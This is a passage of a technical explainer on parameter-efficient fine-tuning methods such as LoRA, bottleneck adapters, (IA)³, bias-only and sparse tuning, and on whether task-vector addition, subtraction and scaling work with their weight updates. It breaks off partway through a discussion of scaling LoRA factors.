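# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and whether task-vector steering works with it

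## What task vectors are and what transfer would mean

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a large neural network to a new task by training only a small share of its parameters, often less than one percent. Task-vector steering changes a network's behavior without further training. A developer takes the change that earlier fine-tuning made to the network's weights, called a task vector, and adds it to the network, subtracts it, or scales it up or down. Researchers first showed this with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Since then, small, separately stored updates have become a common way to adapt generative models, and it is not obvious that arithmetic on these updates should give the same results.

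### Weights and weight changes

A neural network consists mostly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers called weights. Each layer receives a list of numbers (a vector, $x$), multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, and passes the result to the next layer, usually through a simple nonlinear function. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 8 billion of these weights.

Pretraining on a very large body of text or images gives these numbers their first useful values and produces a base model with general abilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as court rulings or chemistry problems. For any one matrix the outcome is

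$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$, the weight change, is simply the tuned matrix minus the base model's matrix. A weight that stood at 0.50 before fine-tuning and at 0.54 afterwards has an entry of 0.04 in $\Delta W$.

Researchers describe such matrices using quantities such as rank and singular values. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix can act. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because it maps every vector onto the line through the origin and (1, 2). Singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts in each direction. A matrix with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths 3 and 0.1, which are the matrix's singular values. The rank equals the number of singular values above zero, so this matrix has rank 2, although for most purposes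 it behaves like a matrix of rank 1. The full list of singular values therefore describes a weight change better than rank alone.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones; for (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is about 0.71. To compare two weight changes, one writes the entries of each as a single long vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, so two weight changes can have a similarity of 1 even if one is ten times as large as the other.

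### The task vector and its three operations

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2022. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, later gave the idea a formal statement. Write all the weights of the base model as one long vector $\theta_0$, and the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$ as $\theta_t^*$. The task vector is the difference between them:

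$$\tau_t = \theta_t^* - \theta_0.$$

Adding several task vectors to a base model gives a model with weights $\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t$, where the $\alpha_t$ are scaling coefficients. This model should be able to do all the tasks.

Subtraction gives $\theta_0 - \alpha\tau$ and should make the model worse at one task without affecting the others. Someone who wants less of a behaviour can fine-tune a copy of the model to show more of it, compute the task vector and subtract that from the original. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as an advantage that this needs no examples of the model behaving well and no separate unlearning procedure.

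Analogy builds a vector for a task that lacks training data. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) states the rule as follows: if the target task is to task A as task B is to task C, then

$$\tau_{\text{target}} = \tau_A + (\tau_B - \tau_C).$$

Suppose a developer wants a model that rates books, but has only book reviews without ratings and restaurant reviews with them. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the text of the book reviews (A), another on rating restaurants (B) and a third on the text of the restaurant reviews (C). The difference $\tau_B - \tau_C$ should roughly represent what learning to rate adds beyond familiarity with the text, and adding it to $\tau_A$ should give a task vector for rating books.

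The standard test of addition and subtraction uses CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions and can classify pictures by matching them to descriptions. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the benchmark that Ilharco and colleagues had proposed. Its eight image-classification tasks include car models, textures, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. For addition, they summed all eight task vectors. For subtraction, they removed one task at a time and used ImageNet, a large general set of labelled photographs, as a control. The table gives their results for ordinary full fine-tuning, in percent.

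| CLIP model (smallest to largest) | Base model, mean of 8 tasks | After adding 8 task vectors | Normalized accuracy after adding | Target task after subtracting | ImageNet before subtracting | ImageNet after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 63.4 | 60.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 19.2 | 68.3 | 64.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 | 75.5 | 72.5 |

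Normalized accuracy is the combined model's accuracy on a task divided by that of the model tuned on that task alone. In the largest model, addition raised average accuracy by about 21 points over the base model and kept nearly nine-tenths of the accuracy of eight models tuned separately, one per task. Subtraction cut accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.4% to 18.0% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by three points. Addition lost less accuracy in larger models. These results are for image classification and do not by themselves show that a task vector can make a language model more honest or less rude. Addition and subtraction are still the usual tests, however. For example, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) ran both on CLIP and on T5, a family of language models.

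It is somewhat surprising that task arithmetic works, because a network is not a linear function of its weights, and a change in one layer alters the inputs to every later layer. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* makes the same point, and adds that addition relies on the task vectors being roughly perpendicular, with cosine similarities near zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define perfect task arithmetic by how the model behaves with all the vectors added. On an input from task $t$, it should give exactly the output it would give with only $\alpha_t\tau_t$ added, and on an input from none of the tasks, it should give the base model's output. They call the underlying property weight disentanglement, which real models have only in part.

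### The scaling coefficient

Adding the task vector to the base model at full strength ($\alpha = 1$) reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.54 moves only to 0.52, and subtracting at the same strength moves it to 0.48. The definition doesn't specify the best $\alpha$, so experimenters try a range of values and keep the one that works best.

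For addition, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose the coefficient that gave the highest average accuracy over the eight tasks. For subtraction, they chose the one that gave the lowest accuracy on the target task while keeping at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet. They used one coefficient for all eight vectors. Each vector could have its own, but trying ten values for each would mean 100 million combinations.

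In experiments, the best coefficient was typically below 1. Raising both coefficients above 1 when applying two task vectors together made the tasks disrupt each other more and more. Coefficients below 1 make normalized accuracy harder to interpret. If eight vectors are each added at reduced strength, part of the loss in accuracy may come from the reduction and only part from interference, which is the difference between the vectors' joint effect and their separate effects.

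Task arithmetic is "training-free" in the sense that adding the vectors takes no training, but choosing the coefficient by accuracy requires labelled examples on which to score the candidates. A coefficient that suits one kind of task vector may not suit another, because two fine-tuning methods can produce updates of quite different lengths. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tuned the coefficient separately for each kind of model they compared, and a comparison of PEFT with full fine-tuning should do the same.

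Several related techniques use the same terms. Weight-space steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a scaled task vector to its weights or subtracting one from them. Merging combines several task vectors, by simple addition or more elaborate methods, into one model that should do all their tasks. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it runs.

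### Why efficient fine-tuning leaves the matter open

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory because the computer must hold a gradient and optimizer data for every weight, as well as the weights themselves. PEFT avoids most of this. The most widely used method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the base model and learns each weight change as the product of two thin matrices, which are saved in a file called an adapter. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts the usual adapter at about 1% of the model's size, and some are smaller. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) describes a chemistry version of Ministral-8B, an open language model, whose adapter has 8.39 million parameters (33.6 megabytes), compared with the model's 8.02 billion (16 gigabytes).

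Such adapters are easy to obtain. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), the main open-source libraries support LoRA, and a programmer can enable it with two extra commands. *ALTO* (2026), which describes a system for running many LoRA training jobs, lists Azure OpenAI, AWS SageMaker and Google Vertex AI among the cloud services that offer LoRA fine-tuning. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped the family relations of some 63,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Classifiers and other discriminative models mostly came from full fine-tuning. People also mostly used full fine-tuning to adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they used adapters more with each later version. For newer generative models such as Flux and Llama 3, adapters are by far the most common choice.

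Adapters make up a smaller share of downloads than of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning and 16% to models derived by continued pretraining. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning appears at 5%, as a second step on models that someone had already modified. The two findings are compatible because a count of models includes adapters that nobody downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the more than two million models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads each. Adapters therefore don't account for most use of open models, but a person who wants ready-made task vectors for a recent generative model will mostly find adapters.

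Those adapters differ from full weight changes in form as well as in size. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and full fine-tuning can change each of them independently. A rank-16 LoRA update to the same matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, and the resulting weight change has at most 16 nonzero singular values. (IA)³ only rescales some of the model's activations, and sparse fine-tuning leaves most weights unchanged. An update confined to few directions may disturb other tasks less, but several such updates may also use the same few directions and interfere with each other.

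Nearly all of the many studies comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning measure how accurate the tuned model is on its own task, so they do not settle the question. Even the accuracy results are mixed, as the review of earlier work in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows. Across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, LoRA scored an average of 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. On LLaMA 7B, it did worse than full fine-tuning when researchers adapted only two of the attention matrices but matched it when they adapted every linear layer. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA did worse at ranks 16 and 64, while rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

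All these comparisons test only $\theta_0 + \tau$, a single task vector with a coefficient of exactly 1. Steering depends on how the model behaves at other coefficients, including negative ones, and when the vector is combined with others. Two methods could reach the same accuracy through weight changes that point in different directions, and subtracting one might remove only the target behavior while subtracting the other badly damages the model. A method could also be a point less accurate but produce vectors that combine better.

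### Three questions about transfer

The claim that task-vector steering "transfers" to PEFT can mean several things. The weakest is that arithmetic on efficient updates works at all. Compared with the unmodified base model, a model with the adapters added should be better at their tasks, and a model with one subtracted should lose a skill or habit without badly damaging its other abilities. A single well-run experiment can establish this for one method and one model.

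A stronger claim is that task arithmetic works as well with PEFT as with full fine-tuning. To test that, researchers have to train both kinds of update from the same base model on the same data, and give each its own coefficient. They also have to choose a measure of accuracy, and that choice can change which method looks better. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the smallest CLIP model with a linear approximation of itself and added the same eight task vectors, absolute accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, but normalized accuracy rose from 76.5% to 81.9%. Normalized accuracy is measured relative to the model's accuracy on each single task, which was lower for the linear approximation. A PEFT method that learns its tasks less thoroughly could score well on normalized accuracy for the same reason.

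The remaining question is whether an update still works on a base model other than the one it was trained on. This matters in practice because users move on from base models quickly. Hugging Face puts the average engagement with a newly released open model at about six weeks, and its users have built more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If adapters carried over from one version to the next, much of that work would remain usable after each release. The definition of a task vector doesn't guarantee this, because $\tau$ is a difference from one particular $\theta_0$. If the new model's matrices have different shapes, $\tau$ can't be added to them at all, and even if the shapes match, the same position in a matrix may serve a different function. Full fine-tuning has the same problem, so an adapter's failure on a new base model is evidence against PEFT in particular only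 if a fully fine-tuned task vector succeeds there.

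## Which parameters each fine-tuning method changes

The form of a PEFT method's task vector depends on which weights the method changes, and the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to this. Some methods train millions of new parameters without changing any of the base model's matrices, while others change whole matrices by training only a few thousand parameters.

*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for PEFT, gives a definition that covers nearly all the methods. Call the base model's parameters $\Theta$ and the parameters that training may change $\Phi$. Fine-tuning on a dataset $D$ looks for

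$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} L(D; \{\Theta, \Phi\}),$$

where the loss $L$ measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. $\Phi$ can consist of new parameters or of a subset of $\Theta$. In full fine-tuning it is the whole of $\Theta$.

Most models that people adapt this way are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part uses matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. For each token, it then adds up the values of the tokens, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the token's query. A fourth matrix, $W_o$, maps the result back to the original size. The feed-forward part multiplies each token's vector by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second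 matrix $W_2$. Many of these steps also add a learned vector $b$, called a bias, giving $Wx + b$. Layer normalization, which rescales the vectors between the parts, also has a few learned parameters.

### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted two small networks into every transformer layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each of these bottleneck adapters shrinks a vector $h$ from $d$ entries to a much smaller number $m$, applies a nonlinear function $\psi$, expands the result back to $d$ entries and adds it to the original vector. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) writes this as

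$$z = W^{\text{up}}\,\psi(W^{\text{down}} h) + h.$$

One adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters, including biases, or 135,184 when $d = 4{,}096$ and $m = 16$. These parameters start as small random values with a standard deviation of 0.01, so $z$ is almost equal to $h$ and the model at first behaves like the base model. Houlsby and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the starting values were much larger.

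The base model's weight matrices stay frozen, so $\Delta W$ is zero for each of them. A few of the base model's other parameters did change, because Houlsby and colleagues trained the layer-normalization parameters for each task ($2d$ numbers per layer) and the final classification layer.

The nonlinear function $\psi$ prevents a trained adapter from being rewritten as a weight change. The adapter sits directly after a matrix $W$, so without $\psi$ its output would be $(I + W^{\text{up}}W^{\text{down}})Wx$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the same as adding $\Delta W = W^{\text{up}}W^{\text{down}}W$ to $W$. With a nonlinear function, there may be no equivalent weight change. For example, if $W$ is the number 1 and the adapter adds half of its input when that input is positive and nothing otherwise, an input of 2 gives 3 and an input of −2 gives −2. The first result requires a weight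 of 1.5 and the second requires a weight of 1, so no single weight produces both.

A task vector for a bottleneck adapter must therefore cover the added parameters: $\tau = \Phi^* - \Phi_0$, where $\Phi_0$ holds their starting values. It can't be applied to an unmodified base model, which lacks these parameters, and two such vectors are compatible only if their adapters have the same size and sit in the same places. Two models fully fine-tuned from the same base share its weights as their starting point, but two developers who each draw random starting values for their adapters do not share $\Phi_0$. They can agree on starting values in advance or measure from zero, the setting at which an adapter does nothing. Even then, halving all of an adapter's weights does not halve its effect, because its two matrices multiply each other.

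The adapters performed almost as well as full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding, Houlsby and colleagues found that BERT-large scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The adapter method trained only 3.6% as many parameters per task. The adapters' contribution was spread over many layers. Removing them from any single layer lowered accuracy by at most 2% on the two tasks tested, but removing all of them left the model no better than always guessing the most common answer.

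The extra layers also add running time because a computer must process them one after another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that adapters raised GPT-2 medium's running time on a single short text from 19.8 milliseconds to between 23.9 and 25.8, depending on the adapter design. With 32 longer texts at once, the increase was only 2 to 3%.

### LoRA

Hu and colleagues avoided the delay by placing the trained matrices beside the existing matrix and leaving out the nonlinear function. The layer computes

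$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. $W_0$ stays frozen. $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so $\Delta W$ is zero when training begins. For example, if $r = 1$, $B$ is the column (1, 2, 3) and $A$ is the row (4, 5, 6), then their product has the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Six trained numbers determine all nine entries, and every row is a multiple of $A$.

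The factor $\alpha/r$ sets the strength of the update. Here $\alpha$ is a constant chosen before training, separate from the scaling coefficient of task arithmetic. Hu and colleagues divided by $r$ to reduce the need to search for a new learning rate, the size of each training step, when the rank changes. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why this works. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 products, and the expected first update is the same for each of them. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so its expected first update does not depend on $r$.

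A task vector extracted from a LoRA file must include the scaling factor $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank. With the common choice of $\alpha = 32$, this factor is 2 at rank 16 and 0.125 at rank 256, so omitting it makes the vector half as long as it should be at rank 16 and eight times too long at rank 256. Different pairs of $B$ and $A$ can also produce the same $\Delta W$, for example when $B$ is doubled and $A$ is halved, so $\Delta W$ is the right quantity to compare with the weight change from full fine-tuning.

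After training, a developer can compute $W_0 + \Delta W$ and store the sum, which gives a model with the same shape and speed as the original. To switch tasks, Hu and colleagues subtract $BA$ and add the product from another adapter. This is task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1, although they proposed it only as a quick way to change tasks. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, rank-4 updates to the query and value matrices took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

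### How accurate LoRA is

According to work from 2025 and 2026, much of the disagreement among earlier comparisons comes from the learning rate, the layers updated and the amount of training data.

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset. It varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512, searched for the best learning rate in every setting and measured loss instead of benchmark scores. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same pace. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened. This fits the idea that a small update runs out of capacity. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

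Performance depended a good deal on which layers were adapted. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many later studies did the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 update to the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 update to the feed-forward matrices, although the two had similar numbers of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Adapting both sets of matrices was no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone.

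LoRA needed very little capacity in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. On mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' explanation is that each attempt reveals only whether the answer was right, which is about one bit of information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 update to Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters to store them.

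In later work, full fine-tuning still performs slightly better in ordinary supervised training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared it with LoRA in 72 matched settings across nine Qwen and Llama models. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in every setting, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of its improvement over the base model. The LoRA updates were fairly large, training 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. These findings can be reconciled with those of Thinking Machines, because a 2% gap shows up reliably only in closely matched comparisons.

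LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The best rate was about 10 times as high in Thinking Machines' experiments and about 33 times as high in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. These figures may not conflict, because the ratio depends partly on $\alpha$ and the second study found that the loss changes little near the best learning rate.

A badly chosen learning rate can make a fine-tuning method look weaker than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* tested how well a tuned model separates safe from unsafe prompts, with 15 training runs per method at learning rates fixed in advance. On an encoder, a model that classifies text without generating any, ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. Both rates turned out to be four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by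 only 0.2, so about three points of the gap between them probably came from the choice of rate.

The same problem affects comparisons among LoRA variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tested ten LoRA methods, including the original. On commonsense questions with the small model Gemma-3-1B, all ten peaked at about 37% accuracy once each had a suitable learning rate. One variant, LoRA-GA, needed a rate more than ten times lower than plain LoRA, so comparing them at the same rate would handicap one or the other.

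LoRA can therefore usually learn a task about as well as full fine-tuning, provided that it adapts the feed-forward matrices and has enough rank for the data. If task arithmetic fails with LoRA updates trained this way, poor learning of the individual tasks is an unlikely cause. Poor learning is a more plausible cause in studies that adapted only the attention matrices or did not tune the learning rate.

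### Rescaling with (IA)³

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, train no new matrices at all. Their method, (IA)³, trains three vectors per layer, which multiply the keys, the values and the intermediate activations of the feed-forward part. Writing $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry and $\gamma$ for the nonlinear function, the layer computes

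$$l_k \odot (W_kx), \qquad l_v \odot (W_vx), \qquad W_2\big(l_{\text{ff}} \odot \gamma(W_1x)\big).$$

All entries of the three vectors start at 1, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The base model's own parameters stay frozen. The number of trained parameters in a layer is the sum of the vectors' lengths. Liu and colleagues used T0, whose decoder layers attend to both the input text and the output so far, so each decoder layer has two vectors for keys and two for values. For the 11-billion-parameter version of T0, all the vectors take up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for the model.

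Multiplying the output of a matrix by a vector is the same as multiplying each row of the matrix by one number. If $\text{diag}(l)$ is the matrix with the entries of $l$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the weight change for the keys is

$$\Delta W_k = (\text{diag}(l_k) - I)\,W_k.$$

An entry of 1.1 in $l_k$ makes every weight in one row 10% larger, so a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.55. A nonlinear function separates $l_{\text{ff}}$ from $W_1$, but $W_2$ comes directly after $l_{\text{ff}}$, so a developer can fold the vector into $W_2$ by multiplying the columns of $W_2$ by the entries of $l_{\text{ff}}$. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that all three vectors can be folded into the base weights, although *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to PEFT methods, describes $l_{\text{ff}}$ as the one part of (IA)³ that still adds time when the model runs.

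The rank of this weight change can be as high as that of the matrix itself. If $W_k$ has full rank, the rank of $\Delta W_k$ equals the number of entries of $l_k$ that differ from 1. (IA)³ is still much more restricted than this rank suggests, because each row of the weight change is a multiple of the same row in the original matrix. Training can therefore strengthen or weaken a row's existing response but cannot make it respond to something new. Because $\Delta W$ is proportional to $l - 1$, adding or subtracting the short vectors $l - 1$ has exactly the same effect as adding or subtracting the full weight changes.

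Liu and colleagues compared (IA)³ with nine other PEFT methods on the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, using 20 to 70 training examples per task. (IA)³ was the only one to beat full fine-tuning. All the tasks were classification or multiple choice, and the result may not hold for larger datasets or writing longer texts.

### Bias-only tuning

*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only the bias vectors and the final classification layer. The biases start at their pretrained values, and the pretrained weight matrices stay frozen, so $\Delta W$ is zero. A step that computed $Wx + b$ before training computes $Wx + b + \Delta b$ afterward. A task vector still exists in the original sense, because the biases belong to the base model, but it contains only the changes $\Delta b$. Since $\Delta b$ shifts the step's output by the same amount for every input, applying this task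 vector adds constant vectors to the activations, as activation steering does.

Biases make up 0.08% of the parameters of BERT-large. Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained only the biases and got an average of 84.2 on the GLUE validation sets, compared with 84.1 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better on a question-answering task when they used larger training sets.

They also tested whether any equally small set of parameters would work. In the smaller BERT-base, training the biases gave an average score of 82.4, while training the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave 78.5. Not all biases were useful. The key biases did not change at all during training, because a bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score that one query produces, and attention depends only on the differences between those scores.

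### Sparse fine-tuning

Sparse fine-tuning trains only some of the base model's own weights, so subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a task vector in the original sense, with zeros in most positions. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which weights to train, and they record the choice in a mask.

Guo, Rush and Kim (2020), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, learn the mask during training. They write the tuned weights as

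$$\theta_{\text{task}} = \theta + \delta, \qquad \delta = z \odot w,$$

where $\theta$ stays frozen, $w$ holds a proposed change for every weight and $z$ is the mask. A true mask contains only zeros and ones, and training by small steps cannot switch an entry from one to the other. Guo and colleagues therefore let each entry of $z$ take any value from 0 to 1 during training, with a trainable parameter that controls how likely it is to be exactly 0. The changes in $w$ start at zero and nearly all mask entries start at 1. A penalty on the expected number of nonzero entries then pushes the mask towards 0 wherever a change does little to lower the loss. At the end, Guo and colleagues keep the largest 0.5% of the changes, fix the mask and continue training only those.

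On BERT-large, a version of diff pruning that also encouraged dropping all changes to a matrix or bias vector together averaged 80.6 on GLUE, the same as full fine-tuning. The simpler procedure of fully fine-tuning the model, keeping the largest 0.5% of the changes and training those further averaged only 75.5. Diff pruning saves storage but not memory during training, because $w$ and the mask parameters are each as large as the base model.

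Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, use a mask that stays fixed during the final training. They first fine-tune the whole model, which moves the weights from $\theta^{(0)}$ to $\theta^{(1)}$, and select the $K$ weights that moved furthest. Then they return every weight to its pretrained value and train again, this time updating only the selected ones. The result is

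$$\phi = \theta^{(2)} - \theta^{(0)},$$

with at most $K$ nonzero entries. The return to the pretrained values separates this from the simpler procedure that Guo and colleagues tested. Ansell and colleagues designed these vectors for addition: one for a language and one for a task, summed on top of the same base model. For the language vectors they set $K$ to about 7.6 million, or 4.3% of the weights of a multilingual version of BERT. They also had to protect some parameters. Without that, most of the selected weights lay in the table that turns tokens into vectors, and accuracy suffered.

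A developer can also choose the mask before any training and skip the full first pass. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) stores the new values with their positions and writes them over the old ones when someone loads the adapter.

### Prompt tuning and representation tuning

Prompt tuning freezes the whole network and trains a short series of vectors that go in front of the input like extra words. Twenty vectors with 4,096 entries each come to 81,920 parameters. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that the method matched full fine-tuning of T5 only once the models had billions of parameters, and Liu and colleagues could not get reasonable accuracy from it on T0-3B. Prefix tuning is similar but adds trained vectors to the keys and values in every layer (*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models*, a 2024 survey).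 Neither method produces a $\Delta W$, so weight-space steering in the strict sense does not apply to them.

*ReFT* (2024) introduced representation tuning, which also freezes the network and trains small functions that edit its activations. The best-known version, LoReFT, changes an activation vector $h$ only along a few directions, the rows of a matrix $R$. *HEFT* (2025) writes the edit as $h + R^T\big((W(Rh) + b) - Rh\big)$, where $R$, $W$ and $b$ are trained and this $W$ is a small new matrix. The edit applies only at selected layers and token positions. No fixed $\Delta W$ can reproduce it, because a weight matrix acts the same way at every position, so representation tuning is closer to activation steering than to task arithmetic.

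### Parameters trained and entries changed

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 entries, the number of trained parameters can differ greatly from the number of changed weights.

The 131,072 trained numbers of a rank-16 LoRA update, half of them in $B$ and half in $A$, come to 0.78% of the number of entries. Each entry of the weight change is

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} B_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

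Each number in $B$ affects a whole row of the matrix, and each number in $A$ affects a whole column. After training, practically all 16.8 million entries have changed, but the rank of the change is at most 16.

A sparse mask with the same budget changes 131,072 entries, an average of 32 per row, and leaves the other 99.22% untouched. If the entries are scattered at random, almost all rows of $\Delta W$ will be linearly independent and its rank will be close to 4,096. If they instead fill 32 complete rows, the rank of $\Delta W$ cannot exceed 32. A sparse update must store positions as well as values. Each position takes 24 bits, so if the values take 16 bits, the file is about two and a half times as large as LoRA's.

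An (IA)³ vector for this matrix has 4,096 numbers, or 0.02% of the number of entries in the matrix. It can still change every nonzero weight by rescaling each row, or each column for $W_2$, and the resulting change to the matrix can have full rank.

These differences affect how two updates interact when added together. Two LoRA updates change the same 16.8 million entries, so whether they interfere depends on their directions. Two random masks of 131,072 entries share only about 1,024 positions. Masks derived from training may overlap more, since two tasks can rely heavily on the same weights.

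The table uses this matrix throughout, with LoRA at rank 16, a bottleneck adapter of size 16, and sparse masks that select 0.78% of entries. Percentages are out of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries.

| Method | Numbers trained | Entries of the matrix changed | Rank of ΔW | Folds into the base weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 (100%) | Up to all | Up to 4,096 | Already there |
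| Bottleneck adapter | 135,184 (0.81%), in a new module | None | No ΔW | No |
| LoRA | 131,072 (0.78%) | Practically all | At most 16 | Yes |
| (IA)³ | 4,096 (0.02%) | Up to all, by whole rows or columns | Up to 4,096 | Yes |
| Bias-only tuning | 4,096 (0.02%), in the bias vector | None | ΔW is zero | Already there, in the biases |
| Sparse, mask fixed before training | 131,072 (0.78%) | 0.78% | Usually close to 4,096 | Yes |
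| Sparse, mask from a first full pass (Ansell and colleagues) | 100% in the first pass, then 0.78% | 0.78% | Usually high, depends on the mask | Yes |
| Sparse, learned mask (diff pruning) | About 200% while learning the mask, then 0.78% | 0.78% | Usually high, depends on the mask | Yes |
| Prompt tuning | 4,096 per added vector, at the input | None | No ΔW | No |
| Representation tuning (LoReFT) | Depends on the number of directions | None | No ΔW | No |

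## Theory of adding and subtracting adapters

Task arithmetic scales, negates and adds weight changes. A LoRA file stores a weight change as two factors, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change. Some published experiments do arithmetic on the factors, which gives different results from arithmetic on the product. Even when the arithmetic is done on the product, two updates combine well only if the network's output responds to them separately, and most of the theory of task arithmetic is about when that happens.

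### Negating and scaling

Suppose for simplicity that LoRA's constant $\alpha/r$ is 1, so that $\Delta W = BA$. Subtracting this update requires $-BA$. Reversing the sign of every number in the file does not produce it, because

$$(-B)(-A) = BA,$$

just as −2 times −3 is 6. Only one factor may change sign. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, negate $B$ and keep $A$. Negating $A$ instead would give the same weight change.

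(IA)³ needs a different rule because its vectors have no effect when their entries equal 1, not 0. The quantity to reverse is $l - 1$. Setting $l^{\text{neg}} - 1 = -(l - 1)$ gives

$$l^{\text{neg}} = 2 - l,$$

so an entry of 1.1, which strengthens an activation by 10%, becomes 0.9, which weakens it by 10%. For subtraction at partial strength $\lambda$, the entry becomes $1 - \lambda(l - 1)$, or 0.95 when $\lambda = 0.5$.

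Zhang and colleagues also tried reversing every sign. They trained adapters for the language model GPT-2 large on toxic comments and then negated all the adapter parameters. The LoRA version behaved exactly as before, with 34.3% of its sentences still toxic. The (IA)³ version's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 844, compared with 16.4 for the original GPT-2 and 16.9 for a model with a correctly negated (IA)³ adapter. Scaling the negated vector by a smaller coefficient raised perplexity further, to about 59,000 at 0.6 and 3 billion at 0.1, probably because it moved the entries towards 0, which erases the activations, instead of towards 1. None of the output at these two coefficients counted as toxic, so measuring toxicity alone would not have revealed the failure.

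Scaling has a similar trap. Multiplying both LoRA factors by $\lambda$ gives

$$(\lambda B)(\lambda A) = \lambda^2 BA.$$

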